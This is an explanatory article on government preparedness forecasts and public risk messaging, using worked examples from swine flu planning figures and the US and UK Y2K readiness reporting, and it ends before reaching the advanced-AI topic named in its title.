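# Official preparedness forecasts and public messaging for large technological risks, from Y2K to advanced AI

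## What is a preparedness forecast, and why do governments publish one?

A preparedness forecast is a published estimate of how ready a country, sector or set of systems will be for a hazard, and of what will happen if it is not ready. Governments have issued such forecasts for influenza pandemics, floods, power cuts and the Year 2000 computer problem (Y2K), and now issue them for advanced AI. These forecasts involve both risk analysis and public communication, because officials who publish an estimate of a danger must also decide how much to alarm or reassure the public.

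Governments publish these estimates largely because they do not own most of the things that might fail. A ministry can repair its own payroll computer, but it can only persuade or compel a water company, a hospital supplier or a household. The UK publishes a National Risk Register, the public version of a classified assessment. In a statement releasing an early edition, reposted by the law and information blog beSpacific, the government said it wanted people and organisations to think about their own preparedness. Governments also publish estimates so that planners in different places can use the same numbers. The Department of Health's *UK Influenza Pandemic Preparedness Strategy 2011* (2011) acknowledged that its planning assumptions were uncertain, but argued that a common set would prevent much confusion among local and central planners.

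### From readiness to loss

A compliance forecast is an estimate of the share of systems, firms or households that will have made a required fix by a given date. A failure forecast is an estimate of how many systems will stop working or work wrongly. An impact forecast is an estimate of the harm those failures will cause, in lives, money or lost services. Forecasters use the compliance forecast to make the failure forecast, and the failure forecast to make the impact forecast, so errors in the earlier forecasts carry over into the later ones.

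Take an invented country with 1,000 payment systems, all of which need a software fix before 1 January. In June the owners report 700 of them as fixed, a readiness rate of 70%. Officials look at the pace of work and forecast that 950 will be ready in time. Engineers reckon that an unfixed system has a 40% chance of failing on the day, and that a fixed one still has a 2% chance, since repairs sometimes go wrong. Each failure costs £200,000 on average. Then:

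- Compliance forecast: 950 of 1,000 systems, or 95%
- Failure forecast: (950 × 0.02) + (50 × 0.40) = 19 + 20 = 39 systems
- Impact forecast: 39 × £200,000 = £7.8 million

Now suppose that one in ten of the 950 "ready" systems is not ready, because its owner was mistaken or told the regulator what it wanted to hear. That leaves 855 fixed systems and 145 unfixed ones, with about 75 expected failures and a loss of £15 million. A 10% error in reported readiness has nearly doubled the expected loss. This is why independent verification, in which someone other than the system's owner checks its reported readiness, is valuable, and why people argued over how far they could trust the Y2K readiness figures.

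The sum is also an average, so it doesn't show how failures cluster. A common-cause failure is the failure of many systems at once because they share a component or flaw. Suppose all 950 fixed systems use the same date-handling component, and the 2% is the chance that this component is faulty. The expected number of failures among them is still 19, but the actual number will be either 0 or 950. Simultaneous failures would probably cost far more than 950 separate ones, because every owner would need the same engineers at once. The UK added a risk of this general sort, "digital resilience failure", to its register in July 2026. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* (2026) traced the addition to the outage of July 2024, when a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world.

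### The Year 2000 problem

Y2K is the best-documented case in which governments made all three kinds of forecast about one technology and one date. In the 1950s and 1960s memory was expensive, so programmers stored years as two digits, and a computer would therefore read 00 as 1900. *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, gave the example of July 1998 to July 2005, a seven-year interval that a faulty program could calculate as 93 years. After the rollover, Communications of the ACM reported that a video shop's computer had calculated a late fee of $91,250 on a tape, as if it had been out since 1900. The committee warned that a faulty system might crash, print obvious nonsense, or go on producing bad data that nobody would notice until much later. Some embedded chips, the small processors in equipment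 such as pumps and medical devices, used the same shortcut, and engineers had more trouble finding and testing it there. Nobody could postpone the date. Owners also couldn't make themselves safe by fixing only their own systems, because even a bank with perfect software needed electricity, telephone lines and usable data from other banks.

### A worst case is not a forecast

Much of what the public hears as a forecast is a reasonable worst case, a scenario that planners use to prepare for a risk. The UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines it as the worst plausible version of a risk once planners have set aside highly unlikely extremes. Planners who use one are not predicting that it will happen, much as an engineer who designs a bridge to carry a line of loaded lorries is not predicting that traffic.

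The register does contain forecasts, though, in the likelihoods that officials assign to its worst-case scenarios. According to internal guidance that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) published, officials first agree on the worst-case scenario, and departments then enter its likelihood and impacts in a spreadsheet. The Cabinet Office's *Risk assessments* page defines likelihood as the percentage chance that the worst case will occur at least once in the assessment period, which in the 2026 edition is five years for accidents and natural hazards and two years for malicious acts. In the 2026 pandemic scenario, up to half the population falls ill, and officials put the scenario's likelihood at 5–25%. They are therefore forecasting a 5–25% chance of a pandemic on that scale within five years, which somebody could check, rather than predicting that half the country will fall ill.

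The distinction between a planning figure and a prediction is easily lost in press coverage. On 16 July 2009, early in the swine flu pandemic, England's Chief Medical Officer, Sir Liam Donaldson, briefed journalists on the National Health Service's planning figures. Laurance (2009), in *NHS prepares for 65,000 deaths from swine flu*, reported that the NHS was to plan for 30% of the population, about 18 million people, to fall ill and for between 0.1% and 0.35% of them to die, which makes 19,000 to 65,000 deaths. Donaldson said that this was not a prediction and that he could not offer even a rough estimate of likely deaths. Laurance included the caveat in his second paragraph, but the headline gave only the highest figure. Some publications dropped the distinction altogether, even when writing for specialists who might be expected to understand it. In StrategicRISK, a trade magazine for risk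 managers, *British public told not to panic* called 65,000 both the "forecasted death toll" and a worst-case scenario in the same sentence. Nolan (2009), on the BMJ's blog for doctors, wrote of what would follow if the government's "worst case scenario predictions" came true.

About 460 people in the UK had died of swine flu by the end of the pandemic in April 2010, according to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu*, which reported a House of Commons committee's findings. In the UK Parliament's *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies* (2011), the committee's chair, Andrew Miller, said that people take a reasonable worst case to be likely, and he wanted officials to talk about "most probable scenarios" instead. The Department of Health similarly wrote that many people had read "reasonable" as "likely", and that officials had not indicated how improbable a worse outcome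 was. Even Miller had trouble with the vocabulary. He explained the worst case as "a prediction of the worst that might realistically happen" in a later Commons debate, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate* (2011).

Misreading was only part of the problem. Even the lower end of Donaldson's planning range, 19,000 deaths, was about forty times the actual toll, so a journalist who ignored the worst case and printed that figure would also have misled readers. Officials also could not have followed Miller's advice in July 2009 if Donaldson was right that there were too few cases to estimate from.

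Worst-case figures also run high because they take no account of antiviral drugs, antibiotics, hospital care or hand-washing, as the Department of Health explained in 2011. In the department's pandemic scenario, half the population showed symptoms and 2.5% of those people died, which would have meant more than 750,000 deaths in the UK at the time. The same document told local planners to prepare for 210,000 to 315,000 deaths, less than half as many, because the department thought a very widespread virus was relatively unlikely to be very severe as well.

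The United States had a similar episode in August 2009, when a White House advisory panel published what it called a plausible scenario, with 30,000 to 90,000 swine flu deaths. Smithsonian Magazine's *Swine Flu* pointed out that the panel's main conclusion was that preparations were going well, but reporters had focused on the scenario. Within a day, officials at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention were urging caution about the numbers, according to The New York Times' *Agency Urges Caution on Estimates of Swine Flu*. Later, when epidemiologists put the probable toll much lower, *File this under "Shocked, shocked!"*, from the free-market advocacy group CEI, mocked the scenario as though it had been a failed forecast.

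British officials now routinely attach disclaimers to their risk assessments. The Cabinet Office calls the 2026 register a planning tool, not a prediction, and UKHSA, the UK's health security agency, says much the same of the scenarios in its own risk assessment. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* page goes further and recommends that governments assess a wider range of scenarios instead of relying on single worst cases. That seems the better remedy, since Donaldson's clear disclaimer in 2009 did not help much.

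### Scoring a forecast that people act on

For a forecast stated as a probability there are standard tests. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the forecast events occur: if a forecaster gives a 20% chance to each of a hundred events, about twenty of them should happen. The Brier score measures accuracy forecast by forecast. Write the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract it from the stated probability, square the difference, and average over all the forecasts. Zero is perfect, one is as bad as possible, and a forecaster who says 50% to everything gets 0.25. Suppose two agencies each forecast a serious failure in five sectors, and one sector does have a failure:

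- Agency A says 20% for every sector: (4 × 0.2² + 0.8²) ÷ 5 = 0.16
- Agency B says 80% for every sector: (4 × 0.8² + 0.2²) ÷ 5 = 0.52

Agency A did better, and on this tiny sample it was perfectly calibrated. Checking a forecast of a quantity, such as the share of systems fixed by a date, only requires comparing it with the actual figure.

These tests reveal little about forecasts of large technological risks. If one official puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1% and another at 10%, and it does not happen, both receive excellent Brier scores (0.0001 and 0.01), and readers learn almost nothing about which official was right. The UK register is more promising because it assigns likelihood bands to dozens of risks over fixed periods. But the bands are wide, and someone would have to decide whether, say, a moderately bad pandemic counted as the one in the scenario.

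The harder difficulty is that officials publish these forecasts partly so that people will act on them, and that action can stop the forecast from coming true. A forecast that prevents itself in this way is called self-defeating. It is the counterpart of the self-fulfilling prophecy, a term the sociologist Robert Merton coined in 1948 for a false belief that changes people's behaviour until the belief becomes true (Biggs, 2011, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*). The usual example is a rumour that a bank is insolvent, which sets off a run on the bank.

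Suppose no owner of the 1,000 payment systems has started work, and the owners will pay for repairs only if officials announce a failure rate of 10% or more. If officials announce 40%, every owner makes the repairs and 2% of systems fail. If they announce 2%, no owner makes them and 40% fail. No rate they could announce would come true. Real owners respond less abruptly, and where the response is gradual, some figure in between will usually hold. But an official who wants the systems fixed has little reason to look for that figure.

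*Predictions about catastrophic risks are often self-defeating*, on the blog Unfolding Atlas, recommends conditional forecasts to avoid this problem. In its example, officials would say that about 400 systems will fail if nobody makes the fix, and about 39 if the owners of 950 do. Anyone can check the second forecast afterwards. The first remains untested unless some owners did nothing, and those owners may differ from the rest in other ways (their systems may be simpler, for instance). The long dispute over whether repairs prevented a Y2K disaster is about this first kind of forecast. It began at once, in the same Communications of the ACM article that listed the trivial faults and then answered the naysayers.

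When a predicted disaster doesn't happen, any forecaster can claim that the warning prevented it. That claim needs evidence that people acted and that their actions could have prevented the harm. The swine flu forecast would not easily meet that standard. The Department of Health itself says that most people who caught the virus had a relatively mild illness, which probably explains more of the gap between the worst case of 65,000 deaths and the 460 recorded than anything the government said or did.

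### Two audiences

A published forecast reaches both the people who must fix the systems and the people who must live with the failures, and the same figure can mean very different things to them. To the owner of one payment system, the forecast of 39 failures in 1,000 looks like a risk of about 4%, which is easy to put off until next quarter. The true figure for an owner who has not made the fix is 40%, but the owners who need to know this can't see it from the average. A household that relies on twenty of these systems has about a 55% chance (1 − 0.961²⁰) of at least one failing, if failures are independent. The household can do nothing to lower that chance, and most of the failures behind it might be trivial.

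Owners have other reasons to discount a warning. The Senate committee observed that managers gave Y2K less attention than matters such as market share and product development, that the cost of repairs was hard to justify to shareholders and taxpayers, and that few people wanted to be associated with a repair project that might fail. Officials who say "most systems will be ready" to keep households calm give such managers another reason to wait, but describing the worst case to get managers moving may frighten households needlessly. The Commons committee saw this second problem in the swine flu briefing, where the figure of 65,000 was useful to the NHS and other emergency responders but led to sensational coverage for everyone else.

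One response is to write separate documents for different audiences. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) page states that the register is for risk professionals, businesses and voluntary organisations, and directs households to a different website for advice on preparing for emergencies. This may help with tone, but it cannot stop the register's contents from reaching households, since the register is public and journalists read it.

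A government can fail to act on a frightening forecast if it wrongly believes it is prepared. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report* found that in early 2020 all four UK governments knew of a reasonable worst case in which up to 80% of the population would catch the virus, with a very significant loss of life, but still let February become "a lost month". Baroness Hallett, the inquiry's chair, partly blamed "misleading assurances" that the country was properly prepared, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry*.

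## How did officials measure readiness for Y2K, and could the figures be trusted?

In the United States, federal agencies reported on their own readiness for Y2K, and the White House budget office added up the results. The share of important systems reported ready rose from 21% in May 1997 to 99.9% in December 1999. Most of that rise was genuine, but nobody could infer from even the 99.9% figure that a particular benefit would be paid on time, because each payment relied on many systems, some outside the federal government. Britain instead asked outsiders to rate whole services.

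### How a system came to count as ready

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, declared Y2K a high-risk problem in February 1997. It circulated a draft guide to the repair work in the same month, according to its later review, *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000). The guide set out five phases:

1. Awareness: managers learn about the problem and put someone in charge of it.
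2. Assessment: staff list the agency's systems, decide which matter most, and choose whether to repair, replace or retire each one.
3. Renovation: programmers change the code, or the agency buys a replacement.
4. Validation: testers run the changed system with dates in 2000 and beyond.
5. Implementation: the agency puts the tested system into everyday use.

From 15 May 1997, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agencies' spending for the president, required 24 large agencies to report their Y2K progress every quarter. Each agency listed the systems it considered "mission-critical" and reported how far along the work on them was. OMB then published the totals.

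A repaired system counted as ready only after the last phase, when the agency put it into use. The June 1999 edition of OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* covers 4,068 systems that had originally needed repair. Agencies had renovated 98% of them, validated 97% and put 92% into use. In February the figures had been 96%, 87% and 76%, so an official could have truthfully said then either that programmers had fixed nearly all the systems or that about a quarter of them were not yet ready.

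The headline rate was more favorable than the 92% because it also covered systems that had never needed repair. About a third of the 6,190 systems listed in May 1999 were already compliant or were ones agencies had chosen to replace or retire.

### The readiness rate, 1997 to 1999

The first and last figures in the table below come from the December 1999 edition of *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion*. The 1998 figures come from *Feds Still Failing on Y2K* (1998) and Government Executive (1998), a magazine for federal managers. Dorobek reported the November 1999 figure in *Government nearly ready for 2000, administration says*.

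| Date | Readiness rate | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 21% | more than 6,000 listed |
| August 1998 | 50% | 7,343 listed |
| November 1998 | 61% | no count published with the rate |
| February 1999 | 79% | 1,354 not ready |
| May 1999 | 93% | 5,780 ready, 410 not |
| September 1999 | about 96.5% (calculated) | 217 not ready |
| November 1999 | 99% | fewer than 10 not ready, on a later count |
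| December 1999 | 99.9% | 6,167 ready, 8 not |

The November row mixes two dates. The 99% came from a published report. When John Koskinen, chair of the President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion, later spoke to reporters about the report, he said fewer than ten systems were unfinished, which would mean at least 99.8% were finished.

Agencies gained about six points a quarter up to August 1998, then 11, 18 and 14 points in the next three quarters. Projecting the early pace forward would therefore have underestimated their later progress.

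### Horn's report cards

Representative Stephen Horn, a California Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on government technology, graded each agency from A to F every quarter. The government as a whole got a D-minus in March 1998 and a B-plus on his final report card in November 1999. On the March 1998 card, printed in Government Executive (1998), Horn also projected what share of its systems each agency would have ready by the government's own deadline, the end of March 1999. The table compares some of his projections with the agencies' status six weeks after that deadline.

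| Agency | Horn's projection | Position in mid-May 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Labor | 26% | 100% |
| Transportation | 33% | at least 90%; 46 systems unfinished |
| Defense | 36% | 88%; 264 unfinished |
| State | 40% | 100% |
| Health and Human Services | 74% | at least 90%; 2 unfinished |
| Agriculture | 100% | 96%; 15 unfinished |
| All 24 agencies | 63% | 93%; 410 unfinished |

The overall rate at the deadline must have been between February's 79% and May's 93%, so Horn's 63% was at least 16 points too low. (The coverage is unclear about whether he meant 1 January 2000; if he did, he was even further off.) In November 1998 he made another estimate, that nearly a third of systems would miss the deadline "at the current rate of progress", but the actual share was between 7% and 21%.

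He was better at predicting which agencies would be late. In mid-May 1999, eight of the 15 agencies that he expected to be late still had unfinished systems, compared with two of the nine that he expected to finish on time. Those two, Agriculture and Commerce, had 20 unfinished systems between them. Defense and Justice, to which he gave a D-minus and an F in November 1998, had all eight systems that were still unfinished in December 1999.

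Horn's levels were too low partly because he counted finished systems, while agencies worked on many at once and finished them in batches. In November 1998 he criticised the agency that runs Medicare for completing only seven of its more than 100 critical systems. Six months later its parent department, Health and Human Services, had two unfinished systems in total. Even extending OMB's August and November 1998 rates in a straight line gives only about 78% by the end of March, which agencies had already passed in February.

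Conditions also changed after he made the projections. In August 1998 the Secretary of Defense ordered his department to treat Y2K as a major threat to military readiness, and that October Congress added $3.35 billion in emergency funds. Horn's grades may also have helped, since the Department of Energy told GAO that his report cards got senior managers' attention and motivated them. If so, his forecasts were partly self-defeating. But the department was explaining a success after the event, and nobody can separate the effect of the grades from that of the money.

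The same thing happened on a smaller scale the next year. In September 1999 Horn complained that progress had slowed to "a snail's pace" because Defense had moved only from 88% to 89% in a quarter, according to Government Executive's *Horn* (1999). At that pace a tenth of the department's critical systems would have been unready on 1 January, but by mid-December it had only six left to fix.

British departments erred in the opposite direction when forecasting their own progress. The National Audit Office, which audits the UK government for Parliament, tracked the bodies that had originally planned to finish their critical IT systems by early 1999. In June 1998, 86% of them still expected to meet the target, but by March 1999 only 37% did. By April, 30% had finished, according to the auditors' November report, *The Millennium Threat* (1999). The people doing the work were still too optimistic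 with about a month to go. The right answer will probably lie between an outsider's extrapolation from completed work and an insider's forecast based on the plan, which is a reason to publish both.

### Who checked the agencies' figures?

Agencies decided for themselves which systems were ready. In June 1999 OMB reported that all agencies were independently verifying their results "to varying degrees", a phrase too vague to establish how thorough the checks were.

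Auditors did some of the checking. GAO issued more than 160 reports and testimony statements on Y2K, and Defense's inspector general and the armed services' internal auditors issued more than 200. Some of this work found serious problems. In January 1998 GAO reported that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had an incomplete inventory of its critical systems and no overall strategy for repairing them. The head of the Medicare agency later credited auditors and outside contractors with uncovering problems at the companies that processed its claims. But correcting the readiness rate would require knowing how often "ready" systems turned out not to be ready when outsiders tested them, and a count of audit reports does not provide that.

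Some systems failed after officials had declared them ready. OMB declared air traffic control ready in its December report, but at the rollover an FAA system that detects dangerous wind shifts near the ground stopped working at eight sites for about two hours. Repairs could also cause failures. When London Electricity issued Y2K-compliant keys for its prepayment meters in August 1999, the upgrade corrupted some meters and left about 2,000 customers without power for a few days.

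OMB's figures were also inconsistent. Its June 1999 report gives the number of unfinished systems as 410, but the agency figures it lists add up to 400. It also gives the number under repair as 336 in one place and 87 in another. These discrepancies would barely change a rate of 93%, but a difference of ten systems is larger than the eight that OMB reported as unfinished in December, so the final decimal place of "99.9%" deserves little weight.

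The list of systems was a larger worry. According to Koskinen, no federal agency had a complete inventory of its information technology before Y2K, and an unlisted system could not be counted as unready. Agencies also removed systems from the list by reclassifying them. Defense reported 3,695 mission-critical systems in August 1997 and 2,915 six months later because it had reclassified 780, not repaired them. Civilian agencies reclassified another 470. A member of Horn's staff called this "a bit suspicious".

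There were innocent explanations. Agencies regularly retire old systems, and they had no common definition of "mission-critical." The Defense Department's inspector general found six parts of the department that classified all their systems as mission-critical and three that classified fewer than a tenth that way.

The list of critical systems shrank by 1,153, from 7,343 in August 1998 to 6,190 in May 1999. At worst, if OMB had kept those systems on the list and counted every one as unready, the readiness rate would have been 79% instead of 93% in May 1999, and 84% in December. The true figures were surely much closer to the published ones, because agencies had shut some of those systems down and, by December, had also finished over 97% of their non-critical systems. Reclassification might have inflated the rate considerably in 1998, but it can have had little effect by the end of 1999.

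### Ready systems and unready services

Suppose a benefit payment needs 50 systems, and each has a 99% chance of being ready. If the systems are independent, the chance that all 50 are ready is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. That chance would be about 95% if each system's were 99.9%, and under 3% if each system's were 93%, the federal rate in May 1999.

Real systems are not independent, and the answer depends heavily on where the unready ones are. Take 100 services with 50 systems each, and suppose that 50 of the 5,000 systems are unready:

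- If all 50 belong to one service, 99 services are fully ready.
- If 50 different services have one each, only 50 services are fully ready.
- If the services share a single payment system, and it is among the unready ones, no service is fully ready.

The federal government was fortunate that the last eight systems were all in two departments and that most of them did internal office work.

OMB's check on whole services showed less progress than the readiness rate. In spring 1999 it chose 43 "high-impact" programmes, such as Medicare, food stamps and air traffic control, and told agencies to test each one from end to end with the states, banks and contractors that helped deliver it. In June, Horn gave 14 of the 24 agencies an A or A-minus, but their key programmes had yet to pass, according to Government Executive's *Agencies' systems pass Y2K test, but programs fail* (1999). By mid-October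 agencies had finished testing with outside partners for 17 of the 43. With 40 days to go, Horn still counted 18 programmes as unready (Government Executive, 1999). In mid-December, 99.9% of systems were ready, compared with 30 of the 43 programmes, or 70%.

The gap had more to do with who owned the systems than with multiplying small probabilities. States ran ten of the 13 unfinished programmes, so much of what those programmes relied on was never on the federal list. The 70% figure was arguably too harsh, though, because a programme counted as unfinished if even a few states were behind. By then, 41 of the 55 states and territories had finished all ten state-run programmes, so their residents had no reason to worry about delays in the other 14.

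### Britain's colour ratings

The British government defined its goal in terms of services from the start: "no material disruption" to the essential ones. In 1998 it commissioned the accountants Ernst & Young to map them. They found 58 main processes, such as selling food to customers, supported by about 1,000 smaller ones. Action 2000, a company that the government sponsored but kept at arm's length, grouped the processes into 25 sectors and appointed a "responsible body" for each, often a regulator, to commission an assessment. The service provider, the responsible body and the assessor were normally three separate organisations, according to the auditors' May 1999 report, *The Millennium Threat* (1999). The assessors used four colours:

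- Blue: they had found no risk of material disruption.
- Amber: they saw some risk, but the provider had an agreed plan to contain it.
- Red: they saw a severe risk, and there might not be time to remove it.
- White: they had too little information to judge.

Action 2000 avoided green because people might take it as a guarantee.

Ofwat, the water regulator, hired engineering consultants who sent out questionnaires, visited sites, questioned operating staff and watched tests. The UK Government's *Modernising Government in Action* (2000) reports that the water industry was entirely amber in October 1998 and entirely blue by June 1999. Rail companies rated themselves amber, and outside consultants brought in by the regulator gave the same rating, mainly because suppliers had not produced enough evidence that shared systems were compliant. This outside assessment was still useful because passengers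 had previously had only the companies' own ratings to rely on. By 21 October 1999, 23 of the 25 sectors were wholly blue and none had any red.

The ratings published in April 1999 for hospitals, police, food and several other sectors were interim and rested partly on self-assessment, so the scheme was less independent in places than it sounded. Some sectors received a single overall colour, which could hide a worse rating within the sector. Assessors also mostly judged whether an organisation had run a thorough repair programme, rather than testing its equipment. The meaning of "blue" changed over the year as assessors began to consider things such as continuity plans and arrangements for the New Year period. This made the scheme stricter, so readiness probably improved more over 1999 than the colours alone show.

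Critics objected more to the failure to name individual bodies. Robin Guenier, who ran a rival campaign called Taskforce 2000, dismissed the July 1999 results as a "fudge" and told Tech Monitor (1999) that he wanted "a naming and shaming". Parliament's public accounts committee also wanted the government to name the bodies that still posed a risk. They had a point, because learning that 9% of English health bodies were red that April was of little use to patients who didn't know whether their local hospital was one of them.

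The British ratings were nevertheless more useful to households than the American rate, because they covered services such as water and trains rather than an unnamed set of computers. But they are harder to check afterwards than the American figure, which was a count that anyone with access to the systems could have verified. A blue rating was a forecast about failure with no probability attached, so an assessor who put the chance of disruption at 5% could have given it as honestly as one who put it at 0.1%.

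The British government relied on questionnaires to track its own departments, much as OMB did, and later admitted that the quality of the responses had varied. By September 1999, 82% of central bodies had undergone an external assessment and the rest an internal one, but about a tenth of these reviews dated from before 1999, when continuity plans were still unfinished. Two-thirds of those plans were still untested that September.

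### Outside the lists

The 99.9% figure covered only federal systems. Officials knew much less about others, such as those in town halls, small chemical plants and foreign ports. Dorobek reported that a survey on 1 October 1999 found only half of America's 2,700 emergency call centres were ready. Koskinen was also concerned about health care, schools and small businesses. He was especially concerned about organisations that planned to wait and fix whatever broke, because they would have neither repaired systems nor a contingency plan.

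In Britain, local government lagged well behind the utilities. In July 1999, 92% of local authorities in England and Wales were amber and six in England were red, according to i-FM, a trade publication for building managers. For private firms outside the essential services, Action 2000 relied on surveys in which business leaders and Y2K managers described their own progress. It judged 91% of firms with more than 250 employees to be on track in August 1999, and 73% of those with 10 to 249. The figure of 54% for firms with fewer than ten employees came from a June survey, because Action 2000 left them out of the August one.

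Information about other countries was weaker still. The Foreign Office published statements on individual countries' preparedness, compiled from public and other sources, but it had difficulty verifying them, and they could quickly go out of date. Action 2000's assessors considered foreign suppliers when they rated a service used in Britain. For services that ended abroad, such as delivering a letter to a foreign address, they left out the overseas part because they could not get reliable information about it.

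## What failures did forecasters expect from Y2K, and what happened?

By 1999 most official forecasters in Washington expected scattered failures in the United States and worse ones abroad. A few private forecasters expected a severe recession, and one expected American cities to collapse. Hundreds of computer faults were reported, and the owners fixed most of them quickly. The forecasters who had ruled out a national breakdown were right, and those who expected serious trouble in badly prepared countries were wrong. Many other forecasts were worded so loosely that almost no outcome could have contradicted them.

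### The Senate committee's forecasts

The Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem published the broadest official forecast on 24 February 1999. Its leaders, Robert Bennett and Christopher Dodd, warned in the cover letter that the committee "cannot predict what will occur on January 1, 2000" because the data did not exist. The committee still gave its expectations for each sector, and a year later it listed the faults that had come to light in *Y2K Aftermath* (2000). The table compares those expectations with the reported faults, using the federal readiness count from December 1999 for the government's own systems.

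| Sector | Forecast, February 1999 | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Long nationwide blackout unlikely; local and regional outages a "distinct possibility" | Minor clock faults at several utilities; a 30-minute power cut in Carson City, Nevada | Right about the nation, too vague about localities |
| Telephones | No significant problems | Long-distance service out for about three hours in parts of central Montana | Right |
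| Banks | Cash machines working; enough cash for customers | Duplicate card charges from shops that had not installed a free upgrade | Right |
| Transport | Planes safe; disruption of some flights, trade and public transit possible | Brief faults in two air traffic weather systems; a train-tracking fault at Amtrak's Philadelphia control centre | Right about planes, too vague about the rest |
| Health care | Well behind other sectors; rural and inner-city hospitals at high risk | $50 million of Medicare payments a day late; wrong dates on some medical devices | Too vague |
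| Federal government | Some critical systems not fixed in time; wholesale failure unlikely | Eight of 6,175 critical systems unready in mid-December | Right |
| States and localities | Several states unprepared to deliver benefits; emergency call centres the greatest concern | Some Oregon benefit payments a day late; emergency call faults in several places | Too vague |
| Smaller firms | Many "extremely unprepared"; an average of 3 to 15 days to restore a critical function | Scattered faults in tills, billing and accounts | Nobody kept a full record |

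In most of its clearest forecasts, the committee predicted that something would keep working, and these forecasts came true. It hedged its gloomier forecasts with "may" and "could". Even its correct forecasts are hard to score because it never gave probabilities. If "not likely" meant a 10% chance of a long nationwide blackout, the committee's Brier score for that forecast is an excellent 0.01, but if it meant 40%, the score is 0.16.

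The forecast about federal systems was precise but not very informative. It would have come true if just one of more than 6,000 critical systems had been late, and that delay might not have mattered to anyone outside the system's own office. The committee's overall forecast, that some disruptions would occur and some might be significant, was even less likely to be wrong.

### What failed, and for how long

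The Senate committee found no serious disruption anywhere in the world. The recorded durations on its list of faults range from minutes to weeks. Chicago's weather radar was down for about five minutes, and the chocolate maker Godiva lost every system in its New York shop, including the tills, for up to three hours. Seven of the Navajo Nation police's eight dispatch servers failed, and staff worked by hand until 19 January. Most of the recorded durations are shorter than the 3 to 15 days the committee had expected a disruption to a critical function to last. However, most faults on the list have no recorded duration, and many of the affected systems were not critical.

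Some of the trouble came from the repairs. In Manatee County, Florida, changes meant to fix the date problem delayed utility bills to 20,000 customers by a month. Ameritech had to reprint the government listings in Milwaukee's telephone directory because its newly compliant software introduced errors. Lamonts Apparel, a chain of 38 department stores, filed for bankruptcy protection and partly blamed the unexpected cost of its Y2K work. Forecasters had reason to expect faulty repairs. *The Economics of Y2K and the Impact on the United States*, a Commerce Department study (Brown and Campbell, 1999), reported that some experts had found 5 to 10% of repaired and extensively checked software still defective in some way.

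The committee compiled its list from news services and other public and private sources. It could not verify every incident or show that the date change had caused it, so the list is not a count of Y2K failures. The Montana telephone outage and the Carson City power cut, for example, may have been ordinary faults that occurred around the time of the date change.

Senator Bennett was more worried that the list was too short. According to Deseret News, when he disbanded the committee, he told the Senate that problems overseas had been underreported in the press because many people were embarrassed about them. He said the committee had examples of real problems that people later denied.

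He was probably right about the number of faults. Thirty-two countries reported no incidents on the website of the International Y2K Cooperation Center, a body set up under the United Nations, even though reliable news services had reported many in those countries. Britain was one of the 32, yet surveys found that about 5% of its private firms had suffered computer failures. In France, which was not among the countries the committee named, more than 15% of small businesses had malfunctions.

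The committee also wrote that companies in general, not only foreign ones, had no incentive to report faults. The six countries it named as reporting nothing were Australia, Brazil, Britain, Canada, Germany and Norway, most of them rich countries that few people had worried about. A government might hide a faulty payroll system to avoid embarrassment, but it could hardly hide a city without electricity. Under-reporting therefore makes it very hard to score forecasts of the number of failures, but matters much less for forecasts of serious harm.

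The Senate committee also stopped counting early, publishing its final report on 29 February 2000. The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion published its own, *The Journey to Y2K*, on 29 March, according to The IT Law Wiki. Both reports came too early to test the forecast from Gartner, a technology research firm that advised companies on Y2K. Gartner had expected problems to peak in the middle of 2000, with some lasting into 2003, although the Senate committee expected only minor nuisances for the rest of the year.

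### Would there be a recession?

Edward Yardeni, chief economist at Deutsche Bank Securities in New York, made the best-known forecast with a probability. In *Year 2000 Recession?*, Yardeni (1998) warned of a global recession that could last at least a year and cut American output by at least 4% from peak to trough. He put the chance of a worldwide recession at 30% in July 1997, 40% that November and 60% in March 1998. He raised it to 70% in July 1998, according to American Banker's *Deutsche Bank Economist Sees 70% Chance Year-2000 Glitch Will Cause* (1998).

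An interruption in the supply of oil had helped cause the recession of 1973–74, and Yardeni thought an interruption in the supply of information could do similar damage. He expected owners to fix most systems in time, but feared that the few they missed would disrupt the others. He had no progress reports for private business, so he used the federal government's slow progress as a guide to everyone else's.

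That was a poor guide, because federal agencies later sped up considerably. Many private firms also had more to lose from system failures than agencies did, since their customers could go elsewhere.

No global recession occurred in 2000, and the next US recession began in March 2001. On 3 January 2000, Yardeni conceded that a recession looked unlikely and said he would admit he was wrong if the next few days went smoothly, according to IndustryWeek's *Economist Yardeni Concedes Y2K-Related Recession Unlikely* (2005).

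His forecasts can be checked against what happened, as can two others that were worded as certainties. Ed Yourdon, a well-known writer on software, predicted in March 1998 that New York, Chicago and a dozen other cities would "resemble Beirut" in January 2000, and that the US government would fail on the first day of the year. The computer scientist Peter Norvig, who quotes him, notes that Yourdon softened this view in October 1999. John Koskinen, who chaired the President's Council, told the US House on 4 November 1999 that power grids, telephone networks, financial systems and the main transport systems "will make a successful transition" (International Information Programs, *Y2K Council Chairman Koskinen on Year-end Preparations*, 1999).

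| Forecast | Date | Stated chance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yardeni: global recession | July 1997 | 30% | 0.09 |
| Yardeni: global recession | November 1997 | 40% | 0.16 |
| Yardeni: global recession | March 1998 | 60% | 0.36 |
| Yardeni: global recession | July 1998 | 70% | 0.49 |
| Yourdon: US government fails | March 1998 | treated as 100% | 1.00 |
| Koskinen: main national systems work | November 1999 | treated as 100% | 0.00 |

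Koskinen had an easier task than the other two because he spoke eight weeks before the date and had far more information. Yardeni's scores averaged 0.275, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would have earned by saying 50% every time. One event cannot show that he was badly calibrated, but his scores got worse as the date approached and he learned more, which is more damaging.

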